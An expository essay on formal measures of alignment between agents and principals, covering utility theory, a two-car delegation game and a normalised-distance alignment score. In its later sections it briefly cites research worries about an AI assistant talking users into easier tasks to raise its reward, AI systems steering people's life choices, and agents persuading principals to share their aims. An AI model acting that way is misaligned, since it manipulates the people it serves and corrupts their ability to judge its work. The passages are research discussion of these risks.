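# Formal measures of alignment between an agent and its principal

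## Principals, agents and an example with two cars

In economics, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, which may be a person or an organisation. For example, managers act for shareholders, doctors for patients, and elected officials for voters. Delegation is useful when the agent has more time, knowledge or skill than the principal. The agent needs some freedom to use these advantages, but Korinek and Balwit point out in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) that this freedom also causes problems when the agent's aims differ from the principal's. They count anything as an agent if it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal, including firms, governments and software as well as people.

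People usually judge by feel how well an agent's aims fit those of its principal. Researchers who work on formal measures of alignment try to calculate this from what the principal and the agent want, and ask whether a single number can express how far the two agree. Such a number would let a principal compare two candidates for the same job, or the same machine before and after a design change. Defining it requires an exact account of what "wanting" is, for which researchers draw on decision theory and game theory.

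### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

An outcome is what results when every player has made a definite choice. If one friend goes to the café and the other to the park, the outcome is that they miss each other. Decision theory describes what somebody wants by a preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. Since people often choose without knowing which outcome will follow, the ranking must also cover lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. An example is a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of a holiday in Amsterdam.

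A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utilities calculated from those numbers must reproduce the agent's ranking of lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and who is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, the lottery's expected utility is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Since the traveller is indifferent, Bangkok also has utility 3/4. Amsterdam and Cardiff could equally be given utilities of 1 and 5. Bangkok would then have utility 4, and every comparison between lotteries would stay the same.

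The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares utility to temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, but the warmer of two days has the higher reading on both scales. A theorem of expected utility theory confirms that only the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary.

### Two cars and two passengers

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a small example that contains most of the difficulties. Two self-driving cars, each with one passenger, choose between route A (the autobahn) and route B (the beachfront). A car gets utility 6 for A and 2 for B. If both take the same route, they hold each other up, and each loses 3 on route A or 2 on route B. AB means that the first car takes A and the second takes B. In each cell below, the first car's number comes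 first.

**Payoffs of the agents (the cars)**

| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes A | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes B | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

A pure strategy is one definite choice, such as "take A". *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines mixed strategies as probability distributions over pure ones. If the first car picks its route by tossing a fair coin while the second takes A, the first car faces a lottery with equal chances of AA and BA, and its expected utility is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5.

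A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other, given what the other players do. When the second car takes A, the first car gets 3 from A and 2 from B. When the second car takes B, the first gets 6 from A and nothing from B. Route A is therefore the first car's best response either way, and because the game is symmetric, it is also the second car's. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player plays a best response to the others, so no player gains by switching alone. AA is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, even when mixed strategies are allowed.

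The passengers choose nothing. They do have preferences over the same four outcomes, and these differ from the preferences of the cars.

**Payoffs of the principals (the passengers)**

| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes A | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| First car takes B | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

Sourbut and colleagues call such a pair of tables a delegation game. It is a triple D = (S, u, û), in which S is the set of combinations of pure strategies, u gives each agent's utility for each combination, and û gives each principal's. Both tables have the same strategies, and only the agents choose them. Each principal has exactly one agent and hands over the whole decision. These two assumptions are simplifications, since real firms have many owners and real passengers can grab the wheel.

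Two cars that each respond well to the other end up at AA, where the passengers get utilities of 2 and 3. At BA they would get 4 and 6. The totals are 5 and 10, but adding them assumes that one point means as much to the first passenger as to the second, which preferences alone cannot establish. Ranking BA above AA doesn't require this assumption, because BA is the best outcome for each passenger separately. A passenger's regret is the best attainable utility minus the utility received, so at AA it is 2 for the first passenger and 3 for the second.

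The first car's preferences cause most of the problem. It ranks the outcomes AB, AA, BA, BB from best to worst, while its passenger ranks BA first, AB and BB equal second, and AA last. The second car matches its passenger much more closely. Both rank BA best and BB worst, and they differ only over AA and AB, which the passenger finds equally good and the car does not. If the first car is given its passenger's payoffs and nothing else changes, the second car still takes A, the first car's best response becomes B, and the outcome is BA. This doubles what both passengers get.

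### Agreement, capability and results

An observer who sees both cars on route A can work out that the first passenger did badly, but not why. The car may have preferred the autobahn and chosen well given that preference, or it may have shared its passenger's preferences exactly and made a planning mistake. The action and the result are the same in both cases, but the car needs different goals in the first case and a better planner in the second.

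Sourbut and colleagues therefore measure capability separately, as the degree to which an agent achieves what it prefers, whatever that is. With the other players' strategies held fixed, an agent's capability is the share it secures of the range between its worst and best possible payoffs. The passengers' payoffs don't enter the calculation. With the second car on A, the first car can get between 2 and 3. Taking A gives it a capability of 1, taking B gives it 0, and tossing a coin, which yields 2.5 on average, gives it one half.

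An incompetent agent can even benefit its principal. If the first car, with its original preferences, takes the beachfront by mistake while the second takes the autobahn, its capability is 0 and its passenger gets the best outcome in the table. Good results are therefore poor evidence of agreement. Agreement and capability together also don't guarantee good results when several agents interact. If the passengers had exactly the same payoffs as the cars, the cars would still settle on AA, worth 6 in total, although AB and BA are worth 8. Sourbut and colleagues treat this as a failure of cooperation between the agents rather than a principal's failure to control its agent.

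Korinek and Balwit make a related distinction between goals and actions. In their scheme, the principal first works out which goals would lead to the actions it desires, then conveys those goals to the agent, which turns them into actions of its own. Each step can go wrong. They describe a developer who wants a hiring program free of racial bias and leaves race out of the training data. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are still biased. The developer's goal was sound, and Korinek and Balwit class the case as a failure of implementation.

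They hold that the agent's actions are what matters to the principal, which is hard to dispute. But they note that some definitions of alignment cover only what the system is trying to do, so a failed attempt at the right goal need not count as misalignment. A measure that compares preferences fits those definitions because it covers the agent's goals, while a measure of capability covers whether the agent's actions achieve them.

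### When the agent knows something else

Differences in information can lead to a worse outcome even when principal and agent want the same thing, but they can also make delegation worthwhile. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with two possible states of the world, a and b, which the principal thinks equally likely. One bet pays 1 in state a and loses 1 in state b, and the other does the reverse, so the principal expects 0 from either. The agent has the same payoffs but better evidence. It assigns probability 0.8 to a when a is the true state, and 0.9 to b when b is. It therefore picks the winning bet in either state, and the principal expects 1 from delegating.

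If the agent's beliefs instead favour the wrong state each time, it picks the losing bet and the principal gets −1. The two still agree about the value of every outcome, and the agent still does what is best by its own beliefs. But it now ranks the bets differently, because that ranking depends on beliefs as well as utilities.

Economists have a separate theory for people who share goals but know different things. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions, possibly based on different information. Groves (1973) writes in *Incentives in Teams* that an organisation fits this model if its employees share its head's preferences or behave as if they did. The task in a team is to get each member the information they need for their decisions.

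Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, go further by letting the agent's objectives differ from the principal's. In their account, an incentive problem requires both conflicting objectives and private information. The private information may concern what the agent does (moral hazard) or what the agent knows (adverse selection). If the agent has different objectives but no private information, there is no incentive problem, because the principal can write a contract that controls the agent perfectly.

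LaCroix (2026) writes in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that, in economics, conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. They are not sufficient for the reason Laffont and Martimort give. They are not necessary because an agent with the same incentives as the principal may still do something the principal does not want if it lacks information. Laffont and Martimort would call that a problem of teams rather than incentives, so the disagreement is largely about terminology. Both accounts imply that a result can be bad despite full agreement or good despite disagreement, so comparing preferences alone cannot establish which it will be. The two-car game avoids this complication because it contains no private information.

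### What a measure of agreement should do

Before proposing a score for alignment, Sourbut and colleagues list what it should satisfy. For a single agent and its principal, alignment should be perfect if and only if their preferences are identical, and at its lowest if and only if their preferences are opposite. A near match must therefore score less than perfect. Expressing the same preferences in different numbers should not change the score. Any degree of alignment should also be possible with any degree of capability. Otherwise, the score would confuse the two cars on the autobahn, the one with the wrong goals and the one with the bad planner.

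The most obvious measure does not meet these demands. It adds up the gaps between the agent's number and the principal's number for each outcome. For outcomes AA, AB, BA and BB, the gaps between the first car and its passenger are 1, 3, 2 and 3, which sum to 9. The gaps between the second car and its passenger are 0, 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 1. So far, this fits the impression that the second pair is the better match.

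Doubling the second passenger's payoffs, from 3, 3, 6, 0 to 6, 6, 12, 0, doubles every expected utility, so the passenger ranks all lotteries as before. But the sum of the gaps rises from 1 to 13, which makes the better-matched pair look like the worse one. Even a car with payoffs of 3, 3, 6, 0, which would have exactly the same preferences as the passenger, would be 12 points away from the doubled payoffs. A sound measure has to remove the arbitrary zero and unit from both utility functions before comparing them. Sourbut and colleagues propose a score that measures the distance between utility functions rescaled in this way.

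## What preferences over mixed strategies say about utility

A utility function's zero and unit are arbitrary, but the rest of it describes what a player wants, and a measure of alignment should keep all of that information. How much information it contains depends on what the player ranks. If the first car ranked only the four sure outcomes of the two-car game, any four numbers in the right order would represent its preferences. If it also ranks lotteries over those outcomes, its preferences determine everything about the utility function except the zero and unit. Sourbut and colleagues define preferences in this wider sense, as orderings over mixed strategies, and build their measure on the theorem that follows from this definition.

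### Four axioms

Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people maximise expected utility. As HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* explains, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned this hypothesis into a set of axioms about an agent's preferences over lotteries in 1944. The usual version has four axioms.

Completeness requires a player, given any two lotteries, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires a player who prefers L to M, and M to N, to prefer L to N. Continuity requires such a player to be indifferent between M and some mixture of L and N. This rules out outcomes so bad that even the smallest risk of them would make a gamble unacceptable. Independence requires a player who prefers L to M to prefer a coin toss between L and N to the same toss between M and N, whatever N is and however biased the coin. Both tosses give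 N on one side of the coin, so only the other side should affect the choice.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on outcomes. We can construct such a function for the traveller from the previous section, who finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Independence lets us replace Bangkok with that gamble wherever it is a prize, so a lottery with even chances of Bangkok and Amsterdam becomes a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. We can reduce any lottery in this way to a gamble between Cardiff, the best outcome, and Amsterdam, the worst. Each lottery's chance of Cardiff is then its expected utility, and the traveller prefers the lottery where that chance is higher.

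### Why only the zero and the unit are free

The second half of the theorem is that if u and v represent the same preferences, then v is a positive affine transformation of u, meaning v = a·u + c for some positive number a and some constant c. The proof uses the same gambles.

Suppose the player prefers the best outcome, b, to the worst, w. (A player who is indifferent between all outcomes has a constant utility function, and two constants differ only by an added number.) For every outcome x, continuity implies that some gamble between b and w is exactly as good as x. Let p(x) be the probability of b in that gamble. This probability is unique because independence implies that a greater chance of b is strictly better.

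Now take any utility function u that represents these preferences. The player is indifferent between x and the gamble, so the two must have the same expected utility:

u(x) = p(x)·u(b) + (1 − p(x))·u(w) = u(w) + p(x)·[u(b) − u(w)]

The preferences alone determine the probabilities p(x). The only free choices are u(w), which sets the zero, and u(b) − u(w), which sets the unit. The same equation holds for v, with endpoints v(w) and v(b). Eliminating p(x) from the two equations gives v(x) = a·u(x) + c, with a = [v(b) − v(w)]/[u(b) − u(w)] and c = v(w) − a·u(w). Since u(b) > u(w) and v(b) > v(w), a is positive.

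The converse holds because the expected value of a·u + c is a times the expected value of u, plus c, so the order of the lotteries stays the same. Sourbut and colleagues state the result for games with at least three outcomes. With only two, no outcome lies between b and w, so the preferences just rank the two outcomes.

In the two-car game, the probabilities p(x) are as follows.

| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
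|---|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First passenger | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second car | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second passenger | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

Doubling the second passenger's payoffs does not change the last row of the table. The table also shows where the second passenger and its car disagree. Both would exchange AA for a gamble between BA and BB if the chance of BA were above 1/2. The car would also exchange AB for the gamble if that chance were above 1/3, but the passenger would need it to be above 1/2. If the chance is 40%, the car takes the gamble and the passenger prefers AB.

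### The same order with different preferences

Two players may rank all certain outcomes the same way and still have different preferences over gambles. Suppose one player assigns utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 to a good, a middling and a bad outcome, and another assigns 1, 0.1 and 0. If each must choose between the middling outcome and an even gamble on the other two, which is worth 0.5 to both, the first player chooses the middling outcome and the second chooses the gamble. Their choices differ whenever the gamble's chance of the good outcome is between 0.1 and 0.9.

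Economists call a utility function ordinal if only the order of its numbers matters, and cardinal if the relative sizes of the differences between them also matter. Any transformation that preserves the order of an ordinal function's numbers gives an equally valid function, even if it turns 0.9 into 0.1.

This distinction affects a definition of alignment that Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2026) propose in *ARCANE* for teams of AI agents. In their system, a manager agent questions a stakeholder about a task and turns the answers into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Worker agents then try to produce outputs that score well on the rubric, and the score serves as a proxy for the stakeholder's true utility. Masters and colleagues call the system functionally aligned if the proxy and the true utility rank all the outputs the agents might produce in the same order. They write that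 optimising the proxy then gives the same optimal policy as optimising the true utility.

This is correct if the agents can choose any output with certainty, because the same output scores highest on both scales. It is also correct for one of the ways they use the rubric, where the workers write several candidates and the system selects the highest-scoring one. The candidates already exist when the system selects one, so the choice involves no chance.

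But a proxy that ranks outcomes in the same order as the stakeholder can still have a different optimal policy when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the manager must choose between a cautious instruction that always leads to a middling report and a bold one that is equally likely to lead to a good or a bad report. The utilities of good, middling and bad reports are 1, 0.9 and 0 for the stakeholder, and 1, 0.1 and 0 under the proxy. The bold instruction has an expected proxy utility of 0.5, against 0.1 for the cautious one, so a manager who maximises the proxy chooses it. The stakeholder then expects 0.5 instead of 0.9. The loss approaches 0.8 as the bold instruction's chance of a good report falls towards 0.1, because the manager still chooses it at any chance above 0.1.

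The objective that Masters and colleagues set for the manager is an expected utility, averaged over the workers' random outputs. Averages of ordinal numbers have no meaning, because stretching the scale can reverse which of two averages is higher. Their appendix comes closer to what the objective needs by considering a stakeholder who picks among several outputs at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with utility. A scoring function that exactly reproduces those probabilities matches the true utility up to a positive scale and a shift within each group of outputs. How often the stakeholder picks a worse output then indicates how much worse it is. This agreement is cardinal, but it depends on the assumed form of the stakeholder's randomness.

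In their experiments, Masters and colleagues used expert-written rubrics to stand in for the stakeholder's utility. On 44 tasks, they compared how these rubrics and the manager's rubrics ordered eight candidate outputs, with a score of 1 for identical orders. The mean score was 0.80 for rubrics that the manager wrote without consulting the stakeholder and 0.87 for those of the fully trained manager. This is evidence that training improves the ranking. These scores can't establish cardinal agreement, since the proxy that prefers the bold instruction would also score 1.

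### Players who mix independently

The uniqueness proof assumed that a player ranks every lottery over outcomes, but some lotteries cannot arise in a game. If the two cars choose their routes independently, they cannot produce an even chance of AB and BA. AA would need to have probability zero, so one car would always have to take B, which would rule out either AB or BA. The cars would need a shared signal, such as a traffic light, to produce this lottery.

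Fishburn (1976) points out in *Axioms for expected utility in n-person games* that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply to a set of lotteries that contains every mixture of its members, and that the lotteries independent players can produce generally do not form such a set. Sourbut and colleagues remark in a footnote that combinations of mixed strategies are equivalent to distributions over outcomes, which is too strong when players mix independently. This leaves a gap in the argument, because more utility functions might fit a smaller set of comparisons between lotteries.

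The uniqueness result still holds. Suppose two utility functions rank all combinations of mixed strategies the same way, and let U and V be their expected values for any such combination. Combinations with equal U must also have equal V, so V is an increasing function f of U. If one player steadily shifts probability from one option to another while the other players' strategies stay fixed, U and V both change along straight lines, so f must be a straight line over the range of values that U passes through.

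In the two-car game, this already completes the proof, because each of the four players' best and worst outcomes differ in only one car's choice. For example, the second passenger's best outcome is BA and its worst is BB. As the second car shifts probability from B to A while the first car stays on B, the passenger's expected utility passes through every value from 0 to 6.

In other games, the best and worst outcomes may differ in several players' choices. Then f consists of straight pieces that together cover the range, and it might bend where they meet. Suppose a player's utility is 1 for AA, 1/2 for AB and for BA, and 0 for BB. A second utility function with 0.7 in place of 1/2 ranks the outcomes in the same order, and f is still straight on each piece. If both players toss a fair coin, each outcome has probability 1/4, so the expected utility is 0.5 on the first function and 0.6 on the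 second. The coin tosses are therefore exactly as good as AB on the first function but worse than AB on the second, so the two functions represent different preferences.

*A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2009) rules out every such bend. Suppose both utility functions are rescaled so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. If the functions still differ, let r be the outcome where the gap between them is largest. Suppose every player chooses its part of the best outcome with probability p and its part of the worst otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 1, the expected utility under the first function changes continuously from 0 to 1, so for some p it equals that function's utility for r. Because the two functions rank everything alike, the expected utility under the second function must also equal its utility for r. The average gap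 over the combination's possible outcomes must therefore equal the gap at r. But the best outcome is one of them and has a gap of zero, and no outcome has a larger gap than r, so the average must be smaller than the gap at r. This contradiction shows that the rescaled functions cannot differ.

Adler and colleagues wrote this proof for two players, but it works for any number. Fishburn had already given axioms for preferences over the mixed strategies of any number of players, and shown that these axioms make utility unique up to a positive affine transformation.

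Adler and colleagues originally made their argument about opponents. Economists had often asserted that if two players rank all mixed strategies in opposite orders, their payoffs sum to zero after suitable rescaling, but Adler and colleagues could find no proof. In *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) extended the result to infinite sets of strategies. They also warn that players who are opposed over pure strategies need not be opposed over mixed ones. Suppose one player assigns 1, 0.9 and 0 to three outcomes and the other assigns 0, 0.9 and 1. They rank the outcomes in opposite orders, yet both prefer the middle outcome, worth 0.9, to an even gamble on the other two, worth 0.5. Testing for perfect misalignment, like testing for perfect alignment, therefore requires comparing preferences over lotteries.

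If each outcome is plotted as a point whose coordinates are the two players' utilities, opposed players' outcomes lie on a line that slopes downwards, as the essay *zero sum is a misnomer* notes, and rescaling cannot change this. For players with identical preferences, the line slopes upwards. The second car and its passenger give the points (3, 3), (2, 3), (6, 6) and (0, 0), so only AB, at (2, 3), is off the line through the others.

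### People who violate independence

Real people's preferences often violate the axioms. The best-known criticism, made by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953, is of independence. In a standard example similar to his, people choose first between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Many take the certain 3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second. But the second choice is the same as the first with only a 25% chance of getting to play, so independence requires the same preference in both.

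No utility function fits both answers. If receiving nothing has utility 0 and receiving 4,000 has utility 1, the first answer implies that the utility of 3,000 is above 0.8. The second implies that a quarter of that utility is less than 0.2, so the utility of 3,000 must be below 0.8.

One reply is that the axioms describe what people should prefer, and that the pair of answers is a mistake. The measure would then compare the agent with a corrected principal, and somebody would have to decide whether to correct the utility of 3,000 to 0.75 or to 0.85. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people depart from expected utility in systematic ways, which a model that only adds random error cannot capture. They suggest treating these departures as a sensible use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to choices people make after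 longer thought. This could narrow the choice of correction, but it would not help if someone still stands by both answers after thinking them over.

The other reply is to give up independence, as several later theories of choice under risk do. This undermines the measure. There may still be a probability at which a gamble on the best and worst outcomes is as good as some third outcome, but it no longer determines how the person ranks other lotteries. Two people could agree on all these probabilities, and so receive a perfect score, but disagree about a lottery with three prizes. An agent that maximises expected utility could also agree with the principal on either of the two choices above, but not both, so it could not be perfectly aligned with this principal.

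### Preferences with gaps

A different objection applies to completeness: two options may be good and bad in such different ways that neither is better, yet they aren't equally good either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. If this person were indifferent, an extra 100 euros for staying would lead them to stay. If they instead have a gap in their preferences, they may still be unable to say which option is better.

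A traditional argument for completeness is that such a person can be exploited. Suppose they hold the option of staying with the 100 euros. They swap it for the option of leaving, which they don't consider worse, and then swap that for staying without the money. They now have something they consider strictly worse than what they started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Thornley's reply that the person can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. Petersen formalized this rule and showed that it protects agents with incomplete preferences.

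Gustafsson, who defends completeness, relies on the principle that a rational choice depends only on what still lies ahead, which forbids such rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the success of the rule as a reason to doubt the principle. Looking back to avoid a sure loss hardly seems irrational, and the exploitation argument is weak if it works only against people who refuse to do so. The experiments that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite indicate that some people's preferences are incomplete, whether or not rationality requires completeness.

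For such preferences, theorists have replaced the single utility function with a set of functions. The player prefers one lottery to another only if it has higher expected utility under every function in the set. A principal's set might, for example, contain every function that assigns 1 to the good outcome, 0 to the bad outcome, and a value from 0.1 to 0.9 to the middling outcome. A measure that compares utility functions would then produce a range of scores, one for each function in the set.

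An agent that assigns 0.5 to the middling outcome would never contradict this principal, but it would settle every comparison that the principal leaves open, such as whether to exchange the middling outcome for a 70% chance of the good one. The agent is therefore perfectly aligned if alignment only requires never acting against the principal's preferences, but not if it requires identical preferences, as Sourbut and colleagues' definition does.

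Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the stricter reading. They worry that an AI system without gaps in its preferences might steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they had decided what they wanted. They also worry that an assistant that cares about its total reward across tasks would have an incentive to talk its user into requesting easier ones. They propose agents that rank all histories with the same schedule of contexts but have no preferences between histories with different schedules. They say it is unclear how to build such agents at scale. An alignment measure for such an agent could give a separate score for each schedule. A single utility function covering all schedules would misrepresent the agent, because it would add comparisons between schedules that the designer left out.

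### Preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also raise an objection that would apply even if everyone satisfied all four axioms. Expected utility theory covers how to satisfy preferences but doesn't establish which preferences are acceptable. People form their preferences from values and reasons, and these can change over time and differ between roles such as parent and worker. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want AI systems to follow standards that suit the systems' social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

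On this view, a measure of agreement could still be correct, but a high score would no longer be a reason to favor the agent. An agent that shares a cruel principal's preferences exactly gets a perfect score. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the score to judge how good an agent is, but less serious for a principal who wants to know whether an agent shares its aims.

Changing preferences are a problem for both. The score can fall because the principal has changed its mind, even if the agent stays the same. It can also rise because the agent has persuaded the principal to want what the agent wants. A measure that only compares two rankings gives the same result whether the agent's preferences or the principal's have changed, so a principal would at least need to record its own preferences before the agent starts work.

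One possible response is to put the agreed standard in the principal's place. If the standard ranks lotteries over outcomes and satisfies the axioms, the same mathematics applies. But many standards concern how a result comes about, such as whether the assistant kept a promise, so an outcome would have to include the history that led to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that utility functions can cover whole histories, but that without further restrictions they become very hard to infer from behaviour. For almost any sequence of actions, there is a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence.

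Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept utility functions within narrow tasks, where they think people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other. A utility function can then represent the result. A passenger who trades comfort against speed on the way to the beach is close to this case. Someone who hands over decisions about where to live or how to be governed is much further from it, and a single score would depend heavily on how the measurer filled the gaps in that person's preferences.

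## Alignment as the distance between normalised utility functions

The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so comparing two players' utility functions requires setting both by the same rule. Sourbut and colleagues subtract a centre from each utility function, divide by its size, and convert the distance between the two results into a score from 0 to 1, which they call individual alignment (IA).

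### Building the score

In a game with four outcomes, a utility function u is a list of four numbers. The first step in normalising u is to subtract the same number, the centre c(u), from each of them. The centre could be the mean of the utilities, or the midrange, which is halfway between the highest and the lowest.

Any choice of centre must change in the same way as the utilities when they are all multiplied by a and increased by b, so that c(a·u + b) = a·c(u) + b. Subtracting the centre from a·u + b then leaves a·(u − c(u)), which does not depend on the arbitrary constant b.

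If adding a constant to every payoff is to leave the normalised utilities unchanged, the centre that is subtracted must rise by the same constant. A misprint in Sourbut and colleagues' worked example shows why. It gives the centre as half the difference between the maximum and minimum payoffs, although their numbers come from half the sum, which is the midrange. The first passenger's payoffs are 2, 3, 4 and 3. Adding 10 to each doesn't change the passenger's preferences, and half the difference stays at 1. Subtracting 1 gives 1, 2, 3, 2 for the original payoffs and 11, 12, 13, 12 for the shifted ones, and no rescaling can make these lists equal. The midrange rises from 3 to 13, so subtracting it gives −1, 0, 1, 0 in both cases.

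The second step removes the unit. A norm m assigns a length to every list of numbers. Only a list of zeros has length 0, doubling a list doubles its length, and the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths. The largest entry, ignoring signs, is one such length, and the root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) is another. Dividing by the norm gives the normalised utility function:

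u_ν = (u − c(u)) / m(u − c(u))

If a player is indifferent between all outcomes, their utility function is zero everywhere after the first step. Normalising it would then mean dividing by zero, so Sourbut and colleagues define the normalised function as zero everywhere.

The paper's Lemma 1 is that two utility functions have the same normalised form if and only if they represent the same preferences. If u and another function represent the same preferences, the other function is a·u + b for some positive a. Subtracting its centre leaves a·(u − c(u)), whose length is a·m(u − c(u)). Dividing by that length cancels a and leaves the normalised form of u. Conversely, each function equals its normalised form multiplied by its length, plus its centre. Two functions with the same normalised form are therefore positive affine transformations of each other, and they rank all lotteries alike. Since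 each preference ordering has exactly one normalised utility function, any distance between normalised functions is a distance between preferences.

The last step measures that distance. If û is the principal's utility function and u the agent's, then

IA = 1 − ½·m(û_ν − u_ν)

Both normalised functions have length 1 (or 0 for an indifferent player), so they are at most 2 apart, and halving the distance keeps the score between 0 and 1. Sourbut and colleagues use the same norm here as in the second step. They require this norm to be strictly convex, which means that the lists of length 1 form a surface without flat parts. This ensures that only opposite preferences can score 0.

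### The score in the two-car game

For their worked example, Sourbut and colleagues use the midrange and the largest-entry norm. The midrange is 3 for all four players. The largest entry that remains is 1 for the first passenger and 3 for everyone else, which gives these normalised utilities:

| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 0 | 1 | −1/3 | −1 |
| First passenger | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
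| Second car | 0 | −1/3 | 1 | −1 |
| Second passenger | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The first car and its passenger differ most at BA, by 4/3, so their score is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The second car and its passenger differ only at AB, by 1/3, so their score is 5/6. Doubling the second passenger's payoffs raised the sum of the raw gaps from 1 to 13, but it does not change the passenger's row of the table or the score.

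A player's normalised utility for x is 2·p(x) − 1, where p(x) is again the chance of the best outcome in the gamble that the player considers exactly as good as x. IA is therefore one minus the largest gap between the two players' values of p(x). For the first car and its passenger, these values are 1/3 and 1 at BA, so the gap is 2/3.

The largest-entry norm is not strictly convex, and Sourbut and colleagues chose it only because the numbers come out cleaner. Their experiments use the mean and the ordinary Euclidean length, which gives the same scores as the root mean square because the two lengths differ only by a constant factor. The first car's payoffs of 3, 6, 2 and 0 have a mean of 2.75, which leaves 0.25, 3.25, −0.75 and −2.75. The root mean square of these is about 2.17. The same steps for the other players give:

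| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 0.12 | 1.50 | −0.35 | −1.27 |
| First passenger | −1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Second car | 0.12 | −0.35 | 1.50 | −1.27 |
| Second passenger | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |

The root mean square of the differences is about 1.53 for the first pair and 0.20 for the second, so the scores are about 0.24 and 0.90. Both versions of the measure rate the second car as a much better match, but they differ on how bad a match the first one is.

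### Alignment and correlation

With the mean and the root mean square, the score depends only on the correlation between the two utility functions. After normalisation, each function has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, and the mean of their products is the Pearson correlation coefficient r. The mean square of the difference is therefore 1 + 1 − 2r, which gives

distance = √(2 − 2r) and IA = 1 − √((1 − r)/2)

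For the first car and its passenger, r is −0.16, and for the second pair it is 0.98. The formula also holds if some outcomes have more weight than others, provided the mean, norm and correlation all use the same weights.

Unrelated preferences, which have a correlation of zero, score 1 − √½, or about 0.29, even though 0.5 is halfway between opposite and identical. This is because normalised utility functions lie on a sphere, and r is the cosine of the angle between them. Unrelated functions are 90 degrees apart, which puts them at 71% of the straight-line distance between opposite points. A score of 0.5 requires a correlation of 0.5, and a score of 0.9 requires 0.98. An agent whose utilities were drawn at random over a large number of outcomes would usually score close to 0.29.

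In the previous section's example, one player assigns utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 to a good, a middling and a bad outcome, and the other assigns 1, 0.1 and 0. Their utilities have a correlation of 0.65, and the pair has a score of 0.58.

*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) uses the plain correlation to measure alignment between a decision-maker and each person the decision affects. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and anyone using it must state the probabilities of the situations it is calculated over. Farzulla warns against replacing it with a measure of how much one party's choices reveal about the other's preferences, because a decision-maker who always did the opposite of what people wanted would be just as predictable as a faithful one.

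With the same weights, IA rises whenever r does, so both measures rank candidate agents in the same order. Correlation has the more natural zero, but IA has the advantage of being based on a distance, which obeys the triangle inequality. If a manager scores 0.9 with the owner and an employee scores 0.9 with the manager, the employee must score at least 0.8 with the owner, because the employee's shortfall with the owner cannot exceed the sum of the other two shortfalls. Correlation does not guarantee this. If the same two pairs each have a correlation of 0.98, the correlation between employee and owner can be as low as 0.92, a shortfall of 0.08 when the other two sum to only 0.04.

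The measures also differ in how they handle indifference. Correlation is undefined if either party values all outcomes equally, and Farzulla notes that such cases need a distance instead. IA uses a distance, which is 1 between an indifferent agent and any principal who has preferences, so the agent scores 0.5. That is well above the 0.29 of an agent with unrelated aims, which seems reasonable, since an indifferent agent has no reason to resist instructions. But because IA ignores the unit of utility, the score does not move gradually to 0.5 as an agent's payoffs shrink towards zero. An agent with the first car's payoffs divided by a million has the same preferences as that car and scores 0.24 with the first passenger, while an agent whose payoffs are all zero scores 0.5.

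### Choosing the centre and the norm

Lemma 1 holds for any norm and any centre that moves with the utility function. The minimum qualifies, for example, because it moves correctly when a is positive. It does not move correctly when a is negative, so opposite preferences would not score 0 with the minimum as the centre. The mean and the midrange move correctly whether a is positive or negative.

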